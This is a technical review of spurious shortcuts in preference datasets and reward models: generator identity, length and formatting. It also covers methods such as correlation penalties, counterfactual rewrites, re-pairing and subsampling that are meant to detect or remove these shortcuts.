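Many preference datasets contain answers from several systems, some of which win more often than others. A learner that recognises a system's style can predict the verdict from generator identity (which model or system wrote the answer) without judging the content. This shortcut is harder to see than length, bold text or a planted phrase, which anyone can check for in an answer.

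Recognition is easy. The classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguished answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy, and shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced it. Word choice therefore seems to be enough to identify a model, and stripping out the formatting would not hide it. Reward models can pick up such cues too, since they memorise which model wrote an answer in human preference data, as Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*

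### Predicting the verdict without the video

The most detailed study of this shortcut, *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, July 2026), uses EmoPrefer, a dataset of human preferences between written descriptions of the emotions in short videos. Annotators watch a clip and choose the description that better fits the person's emotional state. A model that predicts their choices is supposed to check both descriptions against the face, the voice and the events in the clip. *Style over Substance* tested whether a model can predict the choices without doing this.

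The researchers used the dataset's second release, in which seven systems wrote the descriptions and a single annotator judged each of the 2,096 pairs. Removing 471 ties left 1,625 pairs. They trained simple classifiers that never received the descriptions, the video or the sound. The largest used 18 numbers, four describing the lengths of the two descriptions and 14 recording which system wrote each one. For comparison, they also trained two judges with about 7 billion parameters, one that read only the descriptions and one that also received video frames and sound.

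The scores below are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each position and weights the two positions by how often each won. The first description won 1,000 of the 1,625 pairs, so always choosing it scores 46.9, while tossing a coin scores about 51. The length-matched slice contains pairs whose descriptions differ in length by less than 15% of the longer one. The conflict slice contains pairs in which the annotator preferred the description from the system with the lower win rate, calculated from the other folds of the data.

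| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Length-matched (310) | Conflict (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator identity only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator identity | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Text judge | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Audio-visual judge, 12 frames | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Audio-visual judge, 16 frames | 67.2 | 64.9 | 31.2 |

A classifier given only the descriptions' lengths and sources scored within a point of the 12-frame audio-visual judge. Using sources alone lowered its score by only 0.3 points. When the researchers shuffled the source labels, the source-only classifier's score fell to 47.3, about what it would get by always choosing the first description. The trained judges never received the source labels, but they could infer them from the descriptions. A word-count classifier identified the source of a description with 99.5% accuracy,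 compared with 14.3% for guessing.

The length-matched slice shows that matching on one feature controls for little else. Length was useless as a predictor there, but every pair still compared two systems, and the identity classifier lost only two points.

Video did not produce a measurable gain on this slice either. Only the text judge was right on 38 pairs and only the audio-visual judge on 37, so the two judges differed on about a quarter of the pairs, with no net benefit. A slice of 310 pairs could easily miss a true difference of up to about five points.

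Balancing did help with one shortcut in the study, the order of the descriptions. A judge trained on each pair in only one order scored 79.7 with the descriptions in one order and 30.9 with them swapped. The researchers therefore trained the judges on both orders of every pair, which made position uninformative, and averaged the two orders at test time.

### How to read the conflict slice

Yang and colleagues report that trained judges chose the system with the higher win rate on 63–80% of conflict pairs. The rate was 80% for the text judge and 69–73% for the audio-visual judges. A judge trained to write out its reasoning first had a lower rate, 59%, but it was less accurate on the length-matched slice, scoring 58.9 compared with 65.0 for the same model trained to answer directly.

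These rates are high, but label noise alone would put them above zero, because a single annotator's label can be wrong and wrong labels are concentrated in the conflict slice. *EmoPrefer* (Lian, Sun et al., 2025) reports average agreement of 69.3% between annotators on the first release, excluding ties. Two annotators would agree about that often if each independently gave the consensus answer 81% of the time. At the same error rate, roughly 40% of the conflict labels in the second release would be wrong, so a judge that always chose the consensus answer would still pick the system with the higher win rate on about 40% of those pairs. The trained judges' rates are well above that, so label noise explains part of the result but probably not all of it.

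By the same agreement figure, a second human would agree with the recorded label on about 69% of all pairs, only a few points above the content-blind classifier. The benchmark therefore leaves little room for a judge to show that it used the video.

The better conflict scores of the audio-visual judges aren't evidence of video use either. Suppose half of the pairs come from matchups in which one system wins 80% of the time, and half from matchups in which it wins 52%. A judge that always picks the favourite in the first kind and guesses in the second would get 80% of the agreeing pairs and 35% of the conflict pairs right without using the video. To rule this out, a test set needs the two systems in each matchup to win equally often. Yang and colleagues recommend building future versions of the dataset this way.

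A score in the high seventies on unanimous labels doesn't show that a model checked the video. Yang and colleagues' identity classifier scored 79.7 on the first EmoPrefer release, which has such labels. In *MER 2026*, Lian, Jia and colleagues (2026), who organised a competition based on EmoPrefer, tested six untrained models on 379 new pairs that also had unanimous labels. The best, which processes video and sound, scored 78.7, and they concluded that a model needs all the modalities to capture human preferences. But a model without sound got only four fewer pairs right. Two others had an accuracy of 53.03% and a weighted F1 of 36.76, which is exactly what a model scores on that test by always choosing the same position.

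### A penalty for scores that follow the shortcut

Yang and colleagues next tried to remove the shortcut from a reward model by adapting ODIN, a method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed for length. An ODIN reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to the preference pairs. A penalty pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's correlation with length towards one, and another term keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles. After training, the developers discard the length output.

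On a set of human-ranked conversations, the quality output's correlation with length fell to −0.03, while its accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The ordinary reward model was right on 86.8% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer and 39.3% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. With the penalty, these figures were 82.4% and 45.4%, so the gap shrank much less than the correlation did, from 47.5 points to 37. Bu and colleagues started from the same base model and closed their gap completely by training on length-balanced WebGPT pairs, but the datasets differ, so these results don't fairly compare the two methods. It may matter that ODIN calculates its correlation across answers to different prompts, because a score can be uncorrelated with length overall and still rise with length among answers to the same prompt.

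For EmoPrefer, Yang and colleagues used three outputs, for content, length and the generator's win rate. The reward for a description $d$ is

$$r(d) = r_C(d) + r_L(d) + r_G(d),$$

and training adds this penalty to the usual preference loss, together with a term for right angles:

$$\big|\mathrm{corr}(r_C, \text{length})\big| + \big|\mathrm{corr}(r_C, \text{win rate})\big| - \mathrm{corr}(r_L, \text{length}) - \mathrm{corr}(r_G, \text{win rate}).$$

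Each correlation is computed within a training batch, and the win rate is for the system that wrote the description. Only the content output $r_C$ is used at test time.

| Reward model | All pairs | Length-matched | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no penalty | 61.3 | 62.4 | 26.6 |
| Text, content output | 50.5 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| Audio-visual, no penalty | 58.2 | 50.6 | 32.7 |
| Audio-visual, content output | 46.2 | 45.8 | 58.4 |

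The penalty worked as intended on the text model. The content output's correlations with length and win rate fell below 0.1, and it chose the system with the higher win rate on 48% of conflict pairs, about chance. But the content output no longer predicted the annotators' choices.

The labels may contain little besides a general liking for certain systems' styles. Or some systems may describe emotions more accurately, and the penalty may have removed this real difference along with the style, a possibility Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A balanced split would have the same problem, since in the linear analysis it also makes scores uncorrelated with the shortcut on the training pairs, even if the shortcut is correlated with quality.

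The second reading can't explain everything, though. Even if some systems are better on average, each should write some good descriptions and some bad ones. The penalty doesn't remove those differences, so a reward model that detected them should have stayed above chance.

The reward model might have caused the failure instead. It scored one description at a time and was trained on about 1,300 pairs. Even without the penalty, it was five points worse than the text judge, which compared both descriptions directly.

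EmoPrefer has no pairs in which the same system wrote both descriptions. Such pairs would help separate these explanations, because generator identity could not predict which description annotators prefer. If annotators agreed on these pairs but models could not predict their choices, the problem would lie in the models. If annotators did not agree either, the descriptions would probably contain little for a model to learn beyond the differences between systems.

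The audio-visual version overcorrected. Its content output chose the system with the higher win rate on only 42% of conflict pairs. This raised its score on those pairs to 58.4, which would have made the method look successful if they were the only test, but lowered its score on all pairs to 46.2, below chance. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a bias against the shortcut, not better use of the video, and the scores support that interpretation.

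Small batches may have contributed. The audio-visual model processed two pairs at a time, so the penalty may have relied on correlations among four descriptions. With four data points, even unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of around 0.5 or -0.5 by chance. The model without a penalty was also at chance on the length-matched slice (50.6), so there was little content signal to preserve.

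The researchers did not retrain a judge on a balanced split, although the dataset would allow it. They could keep the 552 conflict pairs and an equal number of agreeing pairs, balanced within each matchup, which would leave roughly 1,100 of the 1,625 pairs.

### Preference data from a single pair of models

Some preference datasets are built so that the model that wrote an answer determines its label. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed a cheap recipe in which a larger model writes every preferred answer, a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, and nobody judges the answers. With answers from models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. An expensive dataset with answers from much stronger models and verdicts from GPT-4o raised the same model's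 average to 63.0.

In the same work, Geng and colleagues trained a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs whose preferred answer had three headings and whose rejected answer had two, it wrote 81.1. When they instead trained it on pairs in which both answers had three, it wrote 6.1, almost the same as before. The model had learned from the difference to add headings, and it added far more than either example contained. A small but consistent difference in style between two models could therefore have a large effect on a third model trained on their answers.

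*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, published in October 2026, examines this risk. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's answers and a share $p_r$ of the smaller model's. If the two models write independently, a rule based on that feature alone picks the preferred answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 70% of answers and the smaller one in 40%. A rule that picks the answer with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, will pick the larger model's answer 65% of the time. A check across the whole dataset can miss such a feature. If the larger model uses bold text 40 percentage points more often on maths prompts but 40 points less often on an equal number of coding prompts, the feature looks uninformative overall but gives 70% accuracy within each subject.

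The researchers measured these differences in data from several model pairs. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of cases for two Qwen pairs and 87% for a Gemma pair, but only 44% to 48% for two OLMo pairs. They also described answers to school maths problems by 11 formatting features, such as bullet points, bold text and the way an answer marks its final result. A classifier using only these features ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time in one dataset and 100% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

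Across four trained models, data from a single pair of models, labeled by model size, raised the average benchmark score by about 0.4 points. The original dataset, with answers from many models and labels from a model judge, raised it by 2.5. But reward accuracy during training was about 27 points higher with the single-pair data, which the researchers attribute to learning generator style. Some of that difference could come from easier labels, since a rule based on model size is more regular than a judge's verdicts.

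Intervening on the style features would test the explanation directly, but the researchers considered this impractical for a large and varied dataset, because the relevant features change from subject to subject and nobody can list them all in advance. Instead, they tested the idea indirectly by mixing more generators. With nine generators, the average gain rose to about 1.0 point, though one of the four trained models did slightly worse than with single pairs.

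This is weaker evidence than a decorrelated split would provide. The nine models came from three tiers of ability, and the answer from the higher tier was always labelled as preferred. So a learner that recognised which models wrote the two answers could still predict every label, although any single style feature became less reliable. The nine-model set also used different models from those in the single pairs. When the researchers mixed only the models from the single pairs, the average gain was about 0.65 points.

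Their objection applies to listing style features one by one, but generator identity is a single variable that the experimenter already knows. Balancing it requires some pairs in which the smaller model's answer is preferred. When Geng and colleagues relabelled their best dataset with GPT-4o, the new labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Keeping the other 19.5% and an equal number of matching pairs would give a balanced split with 39% of the data. However, the pairs where GPT-4o's labels contradict the size rule probably include many of its mistakes.

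The relabelled dataset is already a mild version of this experiment. It has the same answers, but generator identity predicts the label 80.5% of the time instead of always. Training on it gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule, so weakening the shortcut by this much did not help.

Results on reasoning tasks also suggest that single-pair data need not be harmful. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, compared answer pairs from two small models with pairs in which a single strong model wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer. The second set controls for generator identity, yet DPO on the two sets led to similar maths performance. Widening the ability gap between the two generators improved results on science and coding.

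In another experiment, the same model wrote both answers in every pair. Average maths accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the researchers marked an incorrect answer as preferred over a correct one. Using the same model for both answers therefore doesn't ensure that training relies on the intended signal.

### Biases present before preference training

Judges that had not been trained on EmoPrefer also tended to choose the system with the higher win rate. Yang and colleagues tested an untrained version of their audio-visual judge, which scored 64.3 on all pairs and chose the system with the higher win rate on 64% of conflict pairs. After training, the 12-frame judge did so on 73%. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, more than half of the trained judge's tendency was present before training. Another untrained model from the Qwen family chose the system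 with the higher win rate on 67% of conflict pairs, and one from the LLaVA family did so on 56%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the untrained judge shares a stylistic preference with the annotators. The result rules out learning from these labels as the source of the agreement, but the judge and annotators could also agree because both favor more accurate descriptions.

A split experiment can still measure what the data adds. If a judge trained on a balanced split followed the win rate on 60% of conflict pairs, that would be 13 points less than a judge with ordinary training. Both judges started from the same model, so the difference would be an effect of the data. The remaining 10 points above chance could reflect a bias from earlier training or a real difference in quality. Testing the starting model too would show whether balanced training changed how often it followed the win rate.

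The same question applies to reward models, because developers usually build them from language models. The linear analysis measures a reward model's weights from zero, but a real reward model inherits its features and some of its preferences from its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than models based on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

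The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two bases with identical preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, but stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, though about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to mitigate it. Models trained from a Qwen base still differed from the other two even after 100,000 pairs. These results cover only one-word answers and two kinds of value, so mitigating another bias could take a quite different amount of data.

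The bias likely persists partly because ordinary preference pairs seldom contrast these values, so they act like a matched split and leave much of the existing preference in place. A balanced split should correct the bias faster, but Christian and colleagues did not test one.

Evidence on whether models inherit preferences for particular generators is more mixed. Fein and colleagues measured how reward scores varied with an answer's likelihood under different language models, a rough indicator of style. The association explained about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4–16% for individual language models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude models used as judges gave higher scores to answers from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that judges share a preference for machine-written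 text but show no detectable extra preference for their own output.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models that differed in both base model and preference data. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also favoured Tulu answers more than reward models trained on Skywork data did. An experiment with only one base model could not have separated the influence of the base model from that of the preference data.

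## Rewriting answers so that one feature changes

A decorrelated split can use only answers already in the dataset. An experimenter can also create new answers by asking a language model to change the suspected feature of an existing answer and leave the rest alone. The original and the rewrite form a counterfactual pair. Researchers test a trained reward model by comparing its scores for the two versions. They also add rewritten answers to the preference data used for training.

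### The quantity a rewrite estimates

Let $Y(1)$ be an answer with the feature and $Y(0)$ the same answer without it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure a reward model's response to the feature by its average treatment effect,

$$\tau(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where $X$ is the prompt. This is reliance with a sign, averaged over answers, so a reward model that adds a point for lists in half of the answers and subtracts one in the other half has an effect of zero. The effect can also depend on the starting point, since adding a list to a plain answer may do more than removing one from an answer that has it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, therefore test suspected features in both directions. When GPT-4o proposed features that might explain one reward model's scores, 46% of them raised the score of the weaker answer when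 added and 44% lowered the score of the stronger answer when removed. Only 36% did both.

Comparing natural answers with and without a feature can't replace rewriting them, because the feature may be correlated with others. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a reward model that penalises typos will seem to reward positive sentiment. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove a more general result for panels of model judges. If the judges' scores mix quality with one irrelevant factor, and both are normally distributed, different mixtures can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no number of scored answers can show which factor is quality. In a perfect counterfactual pair, the two answers differ only in the irrelevant factor, so quality cancels out of the score difference.

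Let $r_D$ be the reward model trained on dataset $D$. Rewriting answers estimates $\tau(r_D)$ for an existing model, but it can't show whether the model's reliance on the feature came from the preference pairs or from the base model. A split experiment trains one model on each of two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, and estimates the difference $\tau(r_D) - \tau(r_{D'})$, which is due to the data.

The two methods work well together because rewritten answers can measure each trained model's reliance on a feature more directly than accuracy on conflict pairs or correlation with length can.

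### When a rewrite changes too much

The main objection to this method is that a rewrite meant to change one feature also changes others. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points per token and 0.3 per fact, and subtracts 0.4 if an answer has typos. An editing model lengthens a 100-token answer to 200 tokens, but it also corrects the typos and adds two facts.

| Version | Tokens | Facts | Typos | Score |
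|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 5 | yes | 1.3 |
| Lengthened | 200 | 7 | no | 2.5 |
| Shortened again, added facts kept | 100 | 7 | no | 2.3 |
| Shortened again, added facts dropped | 100 | 5 | no | 1.7 |

The true effect of 100 extra tokens is 0.2 points. Comparing the original with the lengthened version gives 1.2, six times too much. Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. For an answer $y$ that starts without the feature, they compare

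$$r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite that adds the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,0)$ one that removes it. Neither version in the comparison has typos, so the correction of typos cancels. If the shortened version keeps the added facts, the estimate is 0.2, which is right. If the editor drops them again, the estimate is 0.8.

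Rewriting twice therefore cancels the changes that an editor makes in both directions, but not those that reverse with the direction. The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the unintended changes have the same distribution in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the feature. Reber and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions, but the first is doubtful for length. An editor that lengthens an answer has to add content, and that content is the easiest to cut when it shortens the answer again.

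The method works well for changes that don't depend on direction. Reber and colleagues tested whether a reward model responds to a film review starting with a vowel, which should make no difference, after adding typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second rewrite, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make the opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

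Reber and colleagues then measured several leading reward models. Length had a much smaller effect when they used double rewriting than when they compared natural answers, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler comparison. If their editor did add facts when it lengthened answers, the effect of length alone is probably smaller still. This agrees with the maths tests by Fein and colleagues, in which recent reward models scored padded solutions lower even though their scores rose with length on varied prompts.

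Researchers often use another model to check that a rewrite keeps the original meaning, but that model can approve a rewrite that doesn't. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. Each model saw the change once in the original passage and once with every other sentence reworded. The models wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the reworded passage. One model described the shift from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage.

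Adding a short checklist of things to compare, such as frequency, certainty and causal claims, reduced the false approvals by 24 to 76 points. Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the reworded passages and found a possible further change of meaning in 20, although the editing model had instructions to keep every claim and qualification.

### Five features compared with human preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test reward models on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less of it. The two rewrites formed a pair, and three people decided by majority vote which was better.

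If $\Delta s_i$ is the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, and $h_i$ is 1 when people preferred the version with more of it and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{skew} = \frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac1N\sum_i \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\big|.$$

Skew is how often the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher. Miscalibration is how often the version it scores higher differs from the one people prefer. A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if people prefer the longer version in half of the pairs, and the model scores the longer version higher in half of the pairs, but the two halves are unrelated, miscalibration is 50%.

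Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data. Overall, the models favoured the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases (the skew) and disagreed with people in 39.4% (the miscalibration). Both rates varied widely between features. For structure, skew was 89.5%, but people preferred the structured version about as often, so miscalibration was only 12.6%. For length, the models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the models favoured the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness.

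Some of this disagreement comes from the human verdicts. The published agreement figures imply that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, or less often if they could also declare a tie, as they could here. The length figure for miscalibration is therefore weak evidence about individual pairs, but the difference in skew still shows that people leaned towards shorter versions and the models towards longer ones. For vagueness, the annotators were unanimous on about 57% of pairs, but these annotators were the researchers themselves, who knew what the experiment was about.

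The length pairs also show why the objection about added facts matters. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate the feature with a short sentence about the benefits of exercise and a wordier version that mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. A reward model could prefer the wordier version for these details rather than for its length. The vagueness pairs, in contrast, are meant to differ in content, because the instruction for the less vague version asks for more depth on one point. Vagueness is therefore closer to the absence of a core feature than to a shortcut.

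On the rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked the features, while a strong reward model tended to choose answers with more of them. The difference in a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human verdicts and +0.36 with the model's. To find the cause, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. They suggest that the reward models exaggerated these imbalances.

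That is plausible for structure, but a four-point imbalance is weak evidence for the cause of the jargon bias, which could also have come from the base models or from a feature that accompanies jargon. Training one reward model on pairs balanced for jargon and another on a random subset of the same size would show how much the imbalance contributed, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not do this.

### Retraining with rewritten losing answers

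The researchers instead tried to correct the bias. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to rewrite the losing answer to add it. They left the winning answer unchanged and kept it as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with 250 ordinary examples added for structure and for jargon.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table shows the changes for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

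| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Miscalibration clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. Skew fell for all five features, even though the models had started level with people on structure and below them on sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. It happens because the answer with the feature loses in every new pair. These conflict pairs keep pushing a preference down after it has reached the right level. Adding the feature to the winning answer in half of the pairs, or using ties with random labels, would remove that push.

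The new pairs could also teach a reward model to give lower scores to text that GPT-4o has edited, because GPT-4o wrote the losing answer in all of them but usually not the winning one. This probably doesn't explain the fall in skew, since GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in every test pair. It could still affect the model's scores on other data. Rewriting the winning answers too would prevent this.

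### Changing length and content one at a time

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (November 2025), Kim, Oh and Lee proposed a more elaborate method for separating length from content. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 945,000 variants from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. Content-fixed variants keep the meaning but differ in length, because GPT-4o-mini added or removed filler and repetition. Length-fixed variants stay about the same length but differ in content, for instance by leaving out details. A classifier then checked whether the variants met these conditions and rejected less than 1% of them.

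The researchers used the content-fixed variants to find pairs in which the verdict had depended on length. A reference model scored each original pair, then scored it again with one answer replaced by a variant of a different length. If the model's preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons, they classed the pair as length-biased. They classed 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) this way.

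Suppose the model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A was cut to B's length. The training set then contains a pair in which B beats the shortened A, and pairs in which A beats a version of itself with equal length and worse content. Kim and colleagues trained on 412,286 such pairs.

The reference model, not the original dataset, supplies the label that ranks B above the shortened A. Kim and colleagues assume that when two answers have about the same length, the model's ranking reflects their content. But a model that ranks answers poorly will often reverse its ranking for other reasons, and the dataset's labels favoured the longer answer in all these pairs.

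The reward models' results are not very reassuring. The table shows their accuracy in percent on the four parts of RewardBench and on a set of conflict pairs from Chatbot Arena, in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 71.8 | 48.5 | 33.4 | 42.0 | 24.9 |
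| Retrained, a few added weights only | 73.2 | 49.6 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 24.8 |
| Retrained, all weights | 49.1 | 51.0 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 49.3 |

Kim and colleagues describe the last model as more balanced and much less biased towards length. It did stop favouring longer answers, but it scored about 50% everywhere, so these tests don't show that it had learned to judge content. The linear analysis would predict the middle row, because the two answers in most of the new pairs are similar in length, as in a matched split.

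Tuning a language model against the last reward model gave better results than tuning against the original one. The answers were a little over half as long, and they beat answers from Llama-2-7B-chat 32.6% of the time instead of 28.5%. After adjusting for length, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%. Shorter answers alone can't explain the improvement, because tuning against an ODIN reward model produced answers of similar length that won only 11.3% of comparisons. So the last reward model had apparently learned something useful about the language model's answers, even though its accuracy on the benchmark was no better than guessing.

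### Keeping the answers and changing the prompt

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of these methods, made new pairs by moving existing, unedited answers to other prompts, which rules out rewriting errors. It extended the random pairings that Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023. For each prompt, it used the prompt's own two answers and the four answers to two other prompts. Each of the prompt's own answers is labelled better than each of the other four, which gives eight new preference pairs, and any pair of the other four is labelled a tie, which gives six more.

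In the eight new preference pairs, former winners and former losers appear equally often as the winner and as the loser. Across the dataset, winners and losers in these pairs therefore have exactly the same average length, and the same average amount of bold text, stock phrases and any other feature that can be measured from an answer without its prompt. The method's main advantage is that the experimenter doesn't need to name these features.

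The new pairs reduce the influence of such features on the label, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues go too far in arguing that the pairs remove it altogether. The original pairs stay in the training set, so adding all the new pairs would cut the average difference to a fifteenth of its original size, but not to zero.

They sampled half of the new pairs and kept those for which an ordinary reward model's prediction was wrong by at least 20 percentage points. This produced 2.4 million pairs from an original 700,000. The preferred answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs. In the new set, preferred answers were shorter on average than rejected ones, probably because the filter kept many pairs in which a long but irrelevant answer had caused the ordinary model's error.

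Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from hard chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Language models tuned with the new reward model wrote shorter answers and won more comparisons after adjustment for length (52.5% compared with 33.5%). The researchers also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 10% of the winning answers. The new reward model was less likely than the ordinary one to pick answers with the phrase, but it had trained on more than three times as many pairs, and the comparison doesn't control for that. The ties added little, since leaving them out lowered the adjusted win rate by less than a point and slightly raised the overall score on another benchmark.

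Re-pairing does not help with features that depend on the prompt. An answer can agree with a user's opinion only if it was written for that user's prompt, and in the new pairs such answers are always preferred to answers written for other prompts. Re-pairing may even strengthen a preference for agreement.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine re-pairing with rewriting. A language model lists the core features of a good answer, such as factuality, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The researchers accept that shortcut features may also change, since a clearer answer may be longer. So they also put each pair of versions under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie for training. Accuracy on RewardBench improved by up to 5.4 percentage points.

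This approach depends on a good list of core features. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), Joshi and He found that training on edits of some core features can keep a text classifier from learning the others.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, also leave the answers unchanged, but add a length requirement to the prompt. The reward model learns to score a winning answer lower when the added requirement sets a length limit that the answer breaks, and a losing answer higher when the answer meets the requirement. The method needs no editing model, and the reward model learns that length matters when the user asks for it. The method suits features that a prompt can specify and a program can check, which include length but not vagueness.

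### Rewriting compared with subsampling

Unlike subsampling, rewriting can in theory rule out the length penalty from the linear analysis without anyone measuring quality. The experimenter draws a length at random for every answer and has an editor rewrite the answer to that length, which makes length independent of quality and of the verdict. This works only if the rewriting leaves quality unchanged, so the experimenter has to make an assumption about the editor instead of the data. Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues assigned the feature at random.

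Rewriting answers is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 at 2024 prices to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite. Checking the rewrites carefully costs more because it needs people. Subsampling costs nothing to set up, but every result requires training a new model. Rewritten answers can instead test a finished model, including one that its developer offers only as a service.

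Subsampling also loses data, while rewriting can keep every pair and add more, though the loss may matter less than it seems. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for correcting this kind of imbalance, reviews earlier classification studies in which discarding examples until the groups were equal in size did as well as more complicated methods. In one of those studies, subsampling the larger group kept errors on the smaller group low in very large networks, while giving the smaller group more weight did not.

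A balanced split uses real answers, with combinations of features that a reward model will be given in use. Rewritten answers can combine features in ways that rarely occur, such as 400 words with the content of 50. Such answers help isolate a feature, but a reward model's scores on them may not predict its scores on ordinary long answers. Rewrites by a single editor also share that editor's style.

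*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rewritten answers to weight training pairs instead of training on them. It applies fixed rules to the winning answer in each pair to neutralise features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases. During training, it measures how much the score gap changes when the edited answer replaces the original, and reduces the weight of pairs with large changes to as little as a tenth. A bad edit can't introduce a wrong label, though it can give a pair the wrong weight.

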